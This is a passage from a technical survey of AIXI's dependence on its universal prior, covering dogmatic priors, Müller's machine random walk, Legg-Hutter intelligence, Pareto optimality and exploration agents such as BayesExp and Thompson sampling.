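The guarantee for prediction doesn't carry over to an agent that avoids certain actions. Background knowledge might help by showing that those actions are harmless. But the oracle also shortens the description of any policy someone has written down, including every actual ideology, and so shortens the descriptions of the corresponding threats.

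### Machines that simulate one another

A more ambitious approach is to try to derive the right weights for machines from the machines themselves. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) starts with an example. Let s be a string of a million random bits. An ordinary machine, "Nice", prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000) when it runs on coin flips. Another machine, "Bad", prints s if its program is a single 0, and if its program starts with a 1, it runs the rest as Nice would. Bad is universal, but it prints s with probability at least 1/2.

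Bad can simulate Nice after reading one bit, whereas Nice needs about a million bits to simulate Bad, because it has to be given s. Müller proposes to treat this asymmetry as a sign that a machine is unnatural, using a random walk from machine to machine. After reading one bit of input, a universal machine behaves like some other machine, and for at least one of the two possible bits, that other machine is also universal. The walk moves to that universal machine, or chooses between the two resulting machines by coin flip if both are universal.

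If the walk settled into a stationary distribution, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure that machine's naturalness, and would not depend on where the walk started. For example, if there were only two machines, and the walk moved from Bad to Nice with probability 1/2 and from Nice to Bad with probability 1/1,000, it would spend about 0.2 per cent of its time at Bad. One could then average the predictions of all machines, using these shares as weights.

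Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. The proof builds an endless sequence of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, .... Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it behaves like an ordinary universal machine from then on, which makes Mᵢ universal too. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the sequence. The walk moves from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, from M₃ to M₄ with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least a 28 per cent chance of never coming back, and its long-run share of time at any particular machine is zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, since each machine mostly produces modified copies of itself.

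Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to one chosen machine whenever a particular string appears in its input. If that string has two bits, the walk spends at least a quarter of its time at the chosen machine. But someone has to choose both the machine and the string, so the result still depends on an arbitrary choice.

Even where a stationary distribution exists, it may not give a dogmatic machine a low probability. Müller proves that the ratio of two machines' probabilities lies between limits set by their compilers. If the same limits applied to machines that receive actions, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.001 could be up to about 1,000 times as probable as the ordinary one, because its return compiler is only 10 bits long. The lower limit would be tiny, so the limits alone wouldn't show which machine is more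 probable.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Any machine's outputs can be renamed by a fixed computable rule, for example by swapping every 0 and 1. If one machine can simulate another, its renamed version can simulate the other's renamed version in the same way. The random walk would therefore have to give a machine and its renamed version the same probability. It would likewise have to give a string the same probability as every string it can be renamed to. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities would sum to more than 1.

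Müller expects every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine to fail for this reason. For instance, anyone describing the state of a gas as a string has to choose whether to list positions or velocities first, and changing the order renames every state. The theorem itself covers only methods that treat renamed machines alike. It doesn't rule out a method that favors some names over others, but anyone using such a method has to justify that choice.

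### Symmetric priors

Reward labels are less arbitrary to an agent than other labels, because a reward of 1 is better than a reward of 0. A symmetric prior uses this fact to remove one kind of bias. Leike and Hutter mention a convention, due to Shane Legg and Joel Veness, in which the prior gives a policy of random actions an average value of exactly 1/2 over all environments. One way to do this is to give each environment the same weight as a mirror image that replaces every reward r with 1 − r. The mirror image of hell gives an endless reward of 1, so before the agent has seen anything, the prior gives that environment as much weight as hell.

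This balance can disappear after a single reward. In the following example, the agent chooses between two levers and the discount is γₜ = 0.9^t.

| Environment | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing | 0.45 | 0.6 | Leads to reward 0 forever |
| Mirror of Punishing | 0.45 | 0.4 | Leads to reward 1 forever |
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.6 | Pays 1 |
| Mirror of Harmless | 0.05 | 0.4 | Pays 0, with no lasting effect |

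Starting with the left lever is worth about 0.74, because its reward shows which half of the table the agent is in. Starting with the right lever is worth about 0.52, so the agent pulls left. If the true environment is Harmless, the agent receives 0.6 and rules out both mirror images. It now gives Punishing a probability of 0.9, which makes the right lever worth only 0.1. The agent therefore stays with the left lever forever, although the right one would give a reward of 1 every time. A symmetric prior gives random behaviour a neutral score, but it still allows lock-in.

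### Averaging over all machines

Another way to avoid choosing a machine is to use all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) defines a predictor with a hyperprior, a prior over universal machines. The predictor averages the predictions of all the machines, weighted by the hyperprior, and updates the weights as it sees more data.

Young's method is meant to model learning from a collection of separate texts, as in training a language model, and it has a strong guarantee for that task. If the hyperprior gives the true source of the texts a weight of 2^(−100), the predictor loses fewer than 100 bits relative to that source over the whole collection, however large. Over 1,000 texts, that averages less than a tenth of a bit per text.

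The average doesn't remove bad priors, however. Young proves that mixtures over all universal machines form exactly the same class as ordinary universal mixtures. One half of this is easy to see, since an average of averages is still an average. The other half shows that every universal mixture, including every dogmatic one, is also an average over all machines:

1. Let D be a dogmatic mixture and let c be any average over all universal machines. D is universal, so it already gives c some positive weight.
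2. Choose a number δ smaller than this weight, and remove a share δ of c from D. After rescaling, what remains is another universal mixture, D*, so that D = (1 − δ)D* + δc.
3. Some universal machine produces D*. Give that machine the weight 1 − δ, and spread the weight δ over all the machines in the proportions used by c. The result is D.

If δ is one in a million, the hyperprior puts at least 99.9999 per cent of its weight on a single bad machine and still includes every other one. We now have to choose a hyperprior instead of a machine. Data can change the hyperprior's weights, but if the data come only from following π, they don't favour a machine that predicts well everywhere over one that is wrong only about what happens after leaving π.

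Young concludes that if some machines are better for induction than others, the natural class containing the better ones can't allow arbitrary weights on universal machines or universal mixtures. Otherwise it would include all the bad priors again. A definition of naturalness must therefore restrict the weights as well as the machines.

### Counting only what all machines agree on

One could avoid choosing a machine by disregarding every prediction that depends on the choice. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, apply this rule to a theory that Müller defends and McQueen criticises. The theory describes an observer at any moment as a string of bits, and uses a universal prior for the chances of what the observer will experience next. Its statistical claims are only those that hold for every universal machine, provided the machine stays the same as the string grows.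 They compare this with physics calculations that are reliable only when some quantity is small, even though "small" has no exact definition.

The rule suits prediction, where the forecasts of different machines converge, but it is much less useful for choosing actions. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every deterministic policy, there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal one, so no recommendation to act in a particular way holds for all machines. With an unlimited lifetime, a few results hold on every machine, such as the convergence of the agent's forecasts of its own rewards, but they don't determine which action the agent should take.

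### The dispute over a correct prior

Some people conclude that AIXI needs the correct prior, and that the word "universal" does not fully describe that prior. Müller's example supports this view. Almost everyone would agree that 2^(−1,000,000) is a better probability for a random string of a million bits than 1/2, which suggests that some priors are better than others, and not just as a matter of taste. On this view, the correct prior may be impossible to compute or even to know, but AIXI is incputable anyway. An agent with this prior would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile and need no further correction.

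Judgments like this rule out extreme cases but don't single out one prior. Müller's renaming argument suggests that any candidate has equally good alternatives. How complicated a renaming is also depends on the machine, so it would be circular to defend one prior on the grounds that it needs no renaming and most renamings are complicated.

Others hold that every prior is subjective. *Understanding Generalization* points out that any probability distribution amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, one that gives short codes to whatever the distribution makes likely. A subjectivist can still reject the dogmatic prior because it conflicts with what the designers believe, and can try to build an agent that starts from the designers' beliefs. But nobody can write these beliefs down as weights on all computable environments.

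An agent's choices don't fully reveal its prior either, because they depend on probabilities multiplied by values. An agent that considers hell ten times as likely as a harmless environment acts the same as one that considers them equally likely but gives ten times as much importance to what happens in hell. If a designer can choose both the prior and the values, part of the argument about the correct prior is about what the agent should value.

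Leike and Hutter's conclusion is compatible with either view. They call AIXI a relative theory, which depends on the choice of machine. Universality is enough for a predictor, but an agent needs something more, which could be a restriction on the prior, if someone finds a justifiable one, or a change that makes the agent test its beliefs, such as a period of forced learning.

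## What the constructions do to claims that AIXI is optimal

Before 2015, writers on AIXI called it optimal in several senses. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence, describes AIXI as converging to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, including in bandits, prediction problems and ergodic Markov decision processes. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem and "likely also optimal in other/stronger senses" than those already proved. Leike quotes Hutter's 2005 book: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal."

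The bandit example contradicts the claim about convergence, since a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on the worse arm forever. That claim rests on the self-optimising theorem, whose condition fails for the class of all computable environments.

The other claims depend on what "optimal" means. No policy is best in every environment, so it can't mean that. Suppose that in one environment going left leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and going right leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. A second environment swaps heaven and hell. Whichever way a policy goes first, it does as badly as possible in one of the two environments.

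### Pareto optimality

A weaker standard comes from economics. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter gave a short proof that AIXI meets this standard. Let V(π, ν) be the value of policy π in environment ν before the first step, and suppose some policy π′ did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere. A policy's value under ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, and every weight is positive, so

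V(π′, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π′, ν) > Σ w(ν) · V(AIXI, ν) = V(AIXI, ξ).

But AIXI has the highest possible value under ξ, so no such π′ exists.

The proof requires only that the weights be positive, so it also covers AIXI with a dogmatic prior. The agent that pulls arm A forever is therefore Pareto optimal too, even though it gets only a third of the reward it could get. For a finite lifetime, the indifference prior makes every policy optimal under a single universal mixture. By the same proof, every policy is then Pareto optimal and meets what Hutter called a "necessary condition" for an agent that aims to be optimal.

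### A friendly environment for every policy

Leike and Hutter prove the same result without a limit on the agent's lifetime. Let π be any deterministic policy, and suppose another policy π′ does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one.

1. The two policies earn different values in that environment, so some history that both can produce must lead them to different actions while later rewards still count. Let h be the first such history, meaning the shortest, with ties broken alphabetically. Let k be the step that follows it.
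2. Build an environment μ that replays the percepts of h, whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes π's action at step k, μ pays 1 at that step and forever after. Any other action leads to hell.
3. In μ, both policies see the same percepts and take the same actions until step k. From then on π receives 1 at every step and π′ receives 0, so π's value is higher by Γₖ/Γ₁.

The challenger therefore does worse than π in μ, which contradicts the assumption. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", because they defend π against its challengers.

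For example, let π always pull arm A, and let π′ pull A until it pays 0 and then pull B forever. The discount is γₜ = 0.9^t. If the first pull of A pays 0, the policies first differ at step 2. The friendly environment for π therefore pays 0 at step 1. From step 2 onward, it always pays 1 if the agent pulled A at step 2 and always pays 0 if the agent pulled B. The friendly environment for π′ swaps these two outcomes.

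| Environment | Always A | Switch to B after a zero |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit where A pays 30 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Friendly environment for "always A" | 0.90 | 0 |
| Friendly environment for "switch" | 0 | 0.90 |

In the bandit, switching is clearly better, but neither policy does at least as well as the other in all three environments.

A friendly environment is computable even if π isn't, because it contains only the percepts of one finite history and one action, π(h). If there are two possible actions, one short program rewards the first and another rewards the second. One of these programs is μ, even if we can't tell which. The punishing environment in a dogmatic prior, by contrast, needs π's action after every history.

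The environment also needs very little memory. It has to count up to k and then record whether the agent took the right action, so k + 2 states are enough, or four in the example. Every policy is therefore still Pareto optimal when the class is restricted to environments with finitely many hidden states.

Leike extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random. The friendly environment then rewards an action that π is more likely to take than the challenger is.

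Pareto optimality does exclude some policies when the class of environments is small. Suppose an agent lives for three steps and the class contains only bandits with two arms, A and B, that pay out at fixed rates a and b. One policy pulls each arm once and chooses its third pull by coin flip. A better policy flips the coin only if both arms gave the same result, and otherwise pulls the arm that paid. Its expected third reward is higher by (a − b)²/2, which is never negative and is 0.18 for rates of 0.3 and 0.9. The coin-flipping policy is therefore not Pareto optimal among bandits, but it is in the class of all computable environments, because in one of them A pays and B doesn't on the first two pulls, and then only B gives a reward.

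### Weighing gains against losses

Pareto optimality counts an absurd environment as much as a realistic one. Hutter also proposed a stricter standard that takes the weights into account. A policy π is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every other policy π′,

Σ w(ν) · [V(π, ν) − V(π′, ν)] ≥ 0.

Another policy may do better than AIXI in some environments, but its weighted gains can't exceed its weighted losses. Suppose a policy π′ does worse than AIXI in only one environment, which has a 10-bit description, and loses 0.32 there. In an environment with a 5-bit description, which has 32 times the weight, π′ can gain at most 0.01. In an environment with a 20-bit description, the bound is above 300, which has no effect because a gain can't exceed 1 anyway.

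This standard rules out many policies, but which ones it rules out depends on the weights. In the bandit, always pulling B instead of A gains 0.6 if B is harmless and loses 0.3 if B leads to hell. If the harmless bandit has weight 0.1 and the punishing version has weight 0.9, the expected gain from B is 0.06 − 0.27 = −0.21, so A is the better choice. With the weights reversed, the expected gain is 0.54 − 0.03 = 0.51, so B is better.

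### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A policy's score is its average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν).

The 2007 version uses the weights 2^(−K(ν)) and counts only environments that always produce a next percept. It also limits the total reward in each environment to 1, which makes discounting unnecessary. Leike and Hutter use discounted values and also include defective environments.

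*Universal Intelligence* illustrates the measure with several agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can exploit regularities in many simple environments. These rankings also depend on the weights. On a reference machine that gives chess nine-tenths of the total weight, Deep Blue could easily outscore the simple program.

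The formula for Υ(π) is the same weighted average that defines the value of π under ξ, so Υ(π) = V(π, ξ). AIXI maximises V(π, ξ), so it has the highest Legg-Hutter score. The sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality is Υ(π) − Υ(π′), which is nonnegative for every π′ exactly when π has the highest score. Leike concludes that Bayes optimality, balanced Pareto optimality and maximal intelligence are the same property. They therefore provide only one argument for AIXI. Strictly, Bayes optimality also covers histories that the policy would never produce, which don't affect its score.

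No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment always gives reward 1, another always gives reward 0, and both have positive weight. The policy that minimises expected reward under ξ, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister", has the lowest score. Scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other.

### Which scores are possible

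AIXI is incomputable, and no computable policy reaches the highest or the lowest score exactly. But computable policies can come as close as one likes, because their scores are dense in the set of all scores. A computable policy can approximate any deterministic policy by storing that policy's actions for the first k steps in a table and repeating one fixed action after that. With γₜ = 0.99^t and k = 459, its score is within 0.01 of the original's. If there are two possible percepts, the table needs about 10^138 entries, and for AIXI we have no general method for finding them. The approximating policy is still computable, because some program contains the right table.

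The scores themselves may leave large gaps. Let L be the environment where going left first leads to heaven and going right first leads to hell, and consider the universal mixture

0.999 · L + 0.001 · ξ.

A policy scores above 0.999 if it starts by going left and below 0.001 if it starts by going right, so no deterministic policy scores in between. An agent that goes left and then does nothing useful for the rest of its life still scores within 0.001 of the maximum.

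Leike points out that the gap disappears if policies can choose at random. A policy that flips a fair coin for its first move scores about 0.5, and changing the coin's bias can produce any score between the lowest and the highest.

### Clever on one scale and stupid on another

*Universal Intelligence* concedes that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, although it also lists the measure as objective. Leike and Hutter show how large the change can be.

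Some AIXIs score close to the minimum on another prior's scale. For any mixture ξ used as the scale and any ε > 0, some computable policy scores within ε/2 of the minimum by copying the twin sister for long enough. By the corollary on imitating computable policies, there is a universal prior whose AIXI has a value within ε/2 of this policy's in every environment, and so also on average under ξ. This AIXI therefore scores within ε of the minimum. It still maximises expected reward by its own beliefs, but it takes actions that bring almost as little reward as possible under ξ because it expects anything else to lead to hell.

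One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose an intelligence measure that gives it a low score. Suppose AIXI's first action under ξ is to go left. Let R be the environment where going left leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, and measure intelligence with the mixture (1 − ε)R + εξ. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. This construction requires knowing only AIXI's first action. It works against any deterministic policy, so it reveals a weakness of the measure more than a fault specific to AIXI.

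Conversely, every computable policy π is nearly the most intelligent on some scale. Leike and Hutter derive this from the same corollary, but a simpler construction also works. Suppose an environment with weight 1 − ε gives reward 1 at every step while the agent follows π, and 0 forever once it deviates. Then π scores at least 1 − ε, and no policy can score 1. A policy of doing nothing can therefore score within ε of the maximum. The agent's experience would soon rule out so crude an environment, but a Legg-Hutter score depends only on expected reward as calculated before the first step.

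For a finite lifetime, the indifference prior gives all policies the same score, so the most intelligent policy is also the least intelligent.

### Can a simple machine rescue the measure?

One could reply that nobody would measure intelligence on a machine chosen to distort the scores. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the dependence on the machine perhaps "the most worrying potential problem" with the measure, and tests whether a simple machine gives sensible results. The experiment runs several learning agents in environments defined by random programs in BF, a minimal programming language. The agents expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and minor changes to the machine did not change the results qualitatively.

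This is some evidence that an ordinary machine ranks simple learners sensibly, although the paper describes it as a single data point. It doesn't test an agent whose prior differs greatly from the scale's, and the problems arise with such agents.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the universal machine with the fewest states. The book also notes that AIXI gets the maximum possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. The definition guarantees this only in that case. If the measure used the smallest machine, an AIXI built on that machine would score highest because the two matched, so its score would be no evidence that the machine was a good choice.

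*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that performance in simple environments almost completely determines the score. It gives the example that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the rest contribute almost all of the score. The threshold depends on the machine, but the weights have a finite sum on any machine, so some finite list of environments accounts for all but a small share of the score. Someone can control which environments are on that list by choosing the machine.

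### Optimal by its own prior

None of these results contradicts the original guarantee that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's prior. Genewein and colleagues still give this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, although other agents earn more in some environments.

The guarantee that no policy has a higher value than AIXI under ξ mostly restates the definition, since Hutter defined AIXI as the policy with the highest value under ξ. Two parts go beyond the definition. The first is that a highest value exists, which needs proof. Wyeth and Hutter, who extend AIXI to goals other than collecting rewards, require the goal to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. To see how a highest value can fail to exist, suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/n for first pressing a button at step n, and 0 for never pressing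 it. Waiting one more step before pressing is always better, but waiting forever gets 0, so there is no best policy. Discounting rules out such cases. The second part is the averaging formula, which turns a statement about one artificial environment, ξ, into a statement about average performance across all computable environments.

For a fixed prior, the optimality guarantee is so demanding that no computable policy meets it exactly. But if any universal prior is allowed, the guarantee excludes almost nothing, because every computable policy is within ε of optimal for some such prior. The guarantee's value therefore depends on having a good prior, which universality alone doesn't ensure.

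An example from *Universal Intelligence* shows what a good prior is supposed to contribute. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes one at a time, asking "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering "Yes" and loses it for answering "No". By the thirteenth note the player has learned to answer "Yes", but this time the questioner will shoot anyone who does. *Universal Intelligence* maintains that "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, and that someone who survived by answering "No" would merely be lucky. This seems right only because we share a prior that makes a steady pattern much more likely to continue than to end in a shooting. An agent with a dogmatic prior might answer "No" from the first note onward for fear of being shot. That answer is optimal under the agent's own prior, and AIXI's optimality guarantee applies equally to this agent.

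### How far the guarantee carries over

If two priors are close enough, an agent that is optimal for one also does well on the other's scale. Suppose ξ′ = cξ + (1 − c)ρ, where ρ is some other mixture. An agent that is optimal for ξ′ can fall short of the maximum on ξ's scale by at most

(1 − c)/c,

since a larger loss under ξ would outweigh anything it could gain under ρ. With c = 0.99, the loss is at most about 0.01. With c = 1/2, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, because no value exceeds 1.

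A compiler only one bit long reduces c to 1/2. Let ξ be the mixture from the gap example, with weight 0.999 on the environment where left leads to heaven and right to hell. Let ρ be the environment where left leads to hell and right to heaven, and mix ξ and ρ with weight 1/2 each. Starting with left is then worth slightly less than 0.5 and starting with right slightly more, so AIXI with the new mixture goes right. Measured by ξ, it scores below 0.001, although the maximum is above 0.999.

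The starting prior here is extreme, and a one-bit change to a more ordinary prior would usually do less damage. Still, a one-bit compiler that would barely affect a predictor can make an agent lose almost all the reward it could have obtained.

The same problem affects a stronger claim by Genewein and colleagues. They accept that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but hold that AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set grows broader and approaches the Legg-Hutter score. That follows if the growing set weights tasks as AIXI's prior does. If it approaches a Legg-Hutter score with a different reference machine, AIXI may do badly, as the rigged scale shows. They require AIXI to learn first from the specialised system's training data, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because those data may not show what happens after actions that nobody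 took. To deal with the choice of machine, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from relevant sources and training an approximate universal agent on them, which in effect replaces the search for a natural machine with a choice of data.

Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory because its remaining optimality properties are all either trivial or subjective, although they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI. Leike adds that this holds until someone finds new arguments for AIXI's optimality. Of the standards Leike reviews, only asymptotic optimality is both demanding and independent of the prior, and AIXI doesn't meet it.

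## Adding exploration, and what it costs

An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them, it eventually does about as well as any policy could from then on. AIXI doesn't explore enough to meet this standard in all computable environments. Agents that explore more can meet it, and they also escape dogmatic priors. But they try actions that really are dangerous along with the harmless ones.

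### Three kinds of convergence

Let V*(μ, h) be the highest value that any policy can reach in the true environment μ after history h. The gap is the amount by which the agent's own policy π falls short of it:

V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h).

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of the standard. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to 0 with probability 1 in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to 0. The weak version allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps spent on them goes to 0. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a third version, optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap at step t to go to 0 as t grows.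 Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the discount is γₜ = 0.99^t. The table describes three agents that know which arm is better but still occasionally pull the other, and shows which conditions each agent meets in this environment.

| When the agent pulls the bad arm | Strong | In mean | Weak |
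|---|---|---|---|
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | No | No | Yes |
| Throughout the n-th block of 100 steps, with probability 1/n | No | Yes | Yes |
| At each step t separately, with probability 1/t | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent in the top row makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps, but the gap is at least 0.01 at each mistake, so the gap never settles at 0. The agent in the middle row tosses a coin at the start of each block and follows the result for the whole block. Its bad blocks become rare, but there are infinitely many. After the first pull of each bad block, 99 steps without reward remain, so the gap is about 0.63.

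The agent in the bottom row also pulls the bad arm infinitely often. But no pull commits it to another, so its expected future reward is close to the maximum at every step and gets closer over time.

### Why no Bayes-optimal agent meets the standard

Hutter once conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI can be suboptimal, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to every fixed prior. Orseau later sharpened the theorem to show that for every Bayes-optimal agent, there is a computable environment where the gap is 1/2 at every step from some point on.

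The proof starts with an environment μ that has two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Leaving starts a detour that gives no reward and returns the agent to where it started. The detour is longer the later it starts, so that leaving at step t forfeits all but a fraction 1/t of the remaining discounted reward. With γₜ = 0.99^t, a detour lasts 688 steps if it starts at step 1,000 and 1,375 steps if it starts at step one million.

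1. Suppose the agent took the detour infinitely often. Its true value at the start of each one would be at most 1/t.
2. The agent's forecasts of its own rewards converge to the truth, so its own estimate of the detour's value would also go to 0.
3. μ is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below the initial weight w(μ). Staying is worth 1/2 in μ, so the agent always values staying at w(μ)/2 or more.
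4. Once the detour looks worse than w(μ)/2, the agent stays. This contradicts the assumption in step 1, so there is some step t₀ after which the agent never leaves again.
5. Now let the true environment be identical to μ up to step t₀, and let leaving pay 1 at every step after that. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes this environment from μ, so it stays forever and gets 1/2 per step when it could get 1.

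The changed environment is computable because t₀ is just a number, even if we don't know which one.

The agent's decision to stop exploring would have been correct in μ. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* defends it as reasonable for an agent that may face real dangers.

Lock-in by a dogmatic prior differs from the failure in Orseau's theorem. It can happen even in an ordinary bandit that never changes, and a better prior would avoid it. In Orseau's theorem, the environment is chosen after the prior and is designed to change once that particular agent has stopped exploring. No prior avoids this failure, but it requires a much more contrived environment.

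### What a forced deviation can do

The two failures also respond differently to outside help. In the dogmatic bandit example with ε = 0.1, the agent keeps pulling arm A although arm B gives a reward three times as often. Now someone makes it pull B once.

A reward of 1 from B refutes the punishing environment, and the agent can then compare the arms properly. If B gives 0, the odds of the punishing environment rise, perhaps from 10:1 to 100:1. But the agent has already left the policy, so under this hypothesis both arms will give only zeros, and going back to A would not help. The next reward of 1 from either arm refutes the hypothesis.

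A more cautious designer could prepare for forced deviations. Suppose the prior includes environments where hell follows the first deviation, the second, the third and so on, with relative weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and the ordinary mixture has a relative weight of 0.001. Each harmless pull of B now refutes only one of these environments. If the agent is very patient and the ordinary mixture estimates both arms correctly, the agent needs nine forced pulls before it chooses to continue with B.

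With a smaller weight on the ordinary mixture, the agent would need more forced detours. In Orseau's environments no finite number is enough, because the environment may change after the last detour. To succeed in every computable environment, an agent must therefore keep exploring forever. It must also explore for a whole effective horizon at a time, since an unfamiliar course of action may bring its reward only near the end of that horizon.

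### Exploring when there is enough to learn

BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed, explores whenever it expects to learn enough. It measures learning by the change in its weights. If a stretch of history changes the weights from w to w′, the information gain is

Σ w′(ν) · log₂( w′(ν) / w(ν) ) bits.

This measure has an advantage over surprise, because an agent that sought surprising percepts could spend its life watching coin flips, which remain unpredictable but teach it nothing more about its environment.

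At each step, BayesExp calculates the highest information gain it could expect within its effective horizon. If this is above a threshold, which falls towards 0 over time, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon and ignores rewards. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would.

In a simplified bandit with two hypotheses, a dogmatic prior gives probability 0.091 to a harmless bandit and 0.909 to its punishing twin. Pulling B has an expected information gain of about 0.37 bits. Pulling A doesn't change the two probabilities, so the expected gain from B stays the same while the threshold falls, and the agent eventually pulls B. With ε = 0.001, the threat is stronger and the expected gain is only about 0.01 bits, so the agent takes longer to pull B but still does. AIXI instead compares the threat with the reward it might gain, and pulling A never changes that comparison,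 so AIXI keeps pulling A.

Exploration phases become rarer because an agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn. Finite entropy means, roughly, that identifying the true environment takes a finite number of bits on average.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. With discounts of 1/t², a single exploration phase would last about 99 times the agent's current age. Lattimore and Hutter prove that for the similar discount 1/(t(t+1)), no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. Bayes-optimal agents in ergodic environments need a growing horizon to recover from a bad prior, but a horizon that grows too quickly makes BayesExp's exploration phases too long.

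### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, explores by acting on a random guess. In Leike and colleagues' version, the agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again.

The agent tends to correct its wrong guesses. If it draws an environment that predicts too much reward, the reward doesn't come and the environment loses weight. An environment that predicts too little may be right about what happens while the agent acts on it, but it loses weight when another draw leads the agent to more reward than it predicted. The true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent continues to draw it. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment,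 provided only that the discounts have a finite sum.

Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the agent assigns a probability of about 91 per cent to the punishing environment. When it draws that environment, the optimal policy is to obey the threat. The other 9 per cent goes to the ordinary mixture, but some environments in that mixture also punish deviation, so each draw has at most about a 9 per cent chance of producing one that does not.

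The agent may still pull arm A after drawing an undogmatic environment, because that environment may favour A. But the chance of drawing one doesn't shrink while the agent obeys. If that chance is the full 9 per cent, the probability that 50 draws in a row are all dogmatic is less than 1 per cent.

How long Thompson sampling obeys the threat depends on the prior. In the simplified bandit with ε at one in a million, the agent needs about a million draws on average before it disobeys. With a horizon of 459 steps, that takes about 459 million steps. The universal mixture ξ itself belongs to the class of lower semicomputable environments, so a prior can also give it nearly all the weight, and Thompson sampling then acts like AIXI after almost every draw.

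Thompson sampling can be wasteful when judged by the agent's own prior. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit where arm 1 gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n other arms gives exactly 1, and the rest give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent always chooses arm 1 and never looks for the best arm. Thompson sampling tries half of the other arms on average before finding the best one. If there are 100 other arms and arm 1 gives 0.999, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.1 points over 100 steps compared with always choosing the best arm, and Thompson sampling loses about 50.

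Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, testing an unlikely hypothesis takes two moves. After the first move it would be better to turn back, but the agent has committed to a plan for a whole horizon and makes the second move too. With γₜ = 0.99^t, the agent's value after the first move is at least 0.005 below the optimal value, and this happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, although some later papers credit them with proving that it is.

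### Strong optimality needs chance

In 2015, Leike and Hutter treated strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. Lattimore and Hutter had likewise written in the abstract of their 2011 paper that no agent can achieve it, but their proof covers only deterministic policies.

The argument uses an environment where the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", such as runs that cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With γₜ = 0.99^t, such a run takes 29 steps. Let T be a step after which the policy never chooses "down" 29 times in a row. A second environment is identical until step T, but after that, 29 consecutive "downs" unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never unlocks this reward and gets at most 1/2 per step, while always choosing "down" after T would give a discounted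 average of about 3/4. The gap therefore stays at about 1/4 or more.

A deterministic policy fixes T in advance, and the second environment uses that T in its construction. If the policy is random, there may be no such T, because the agent can always have a small chance of starting another long run. These chances can go to 0 while the agent still explores infinitely often, as in the bottom row of the first table.

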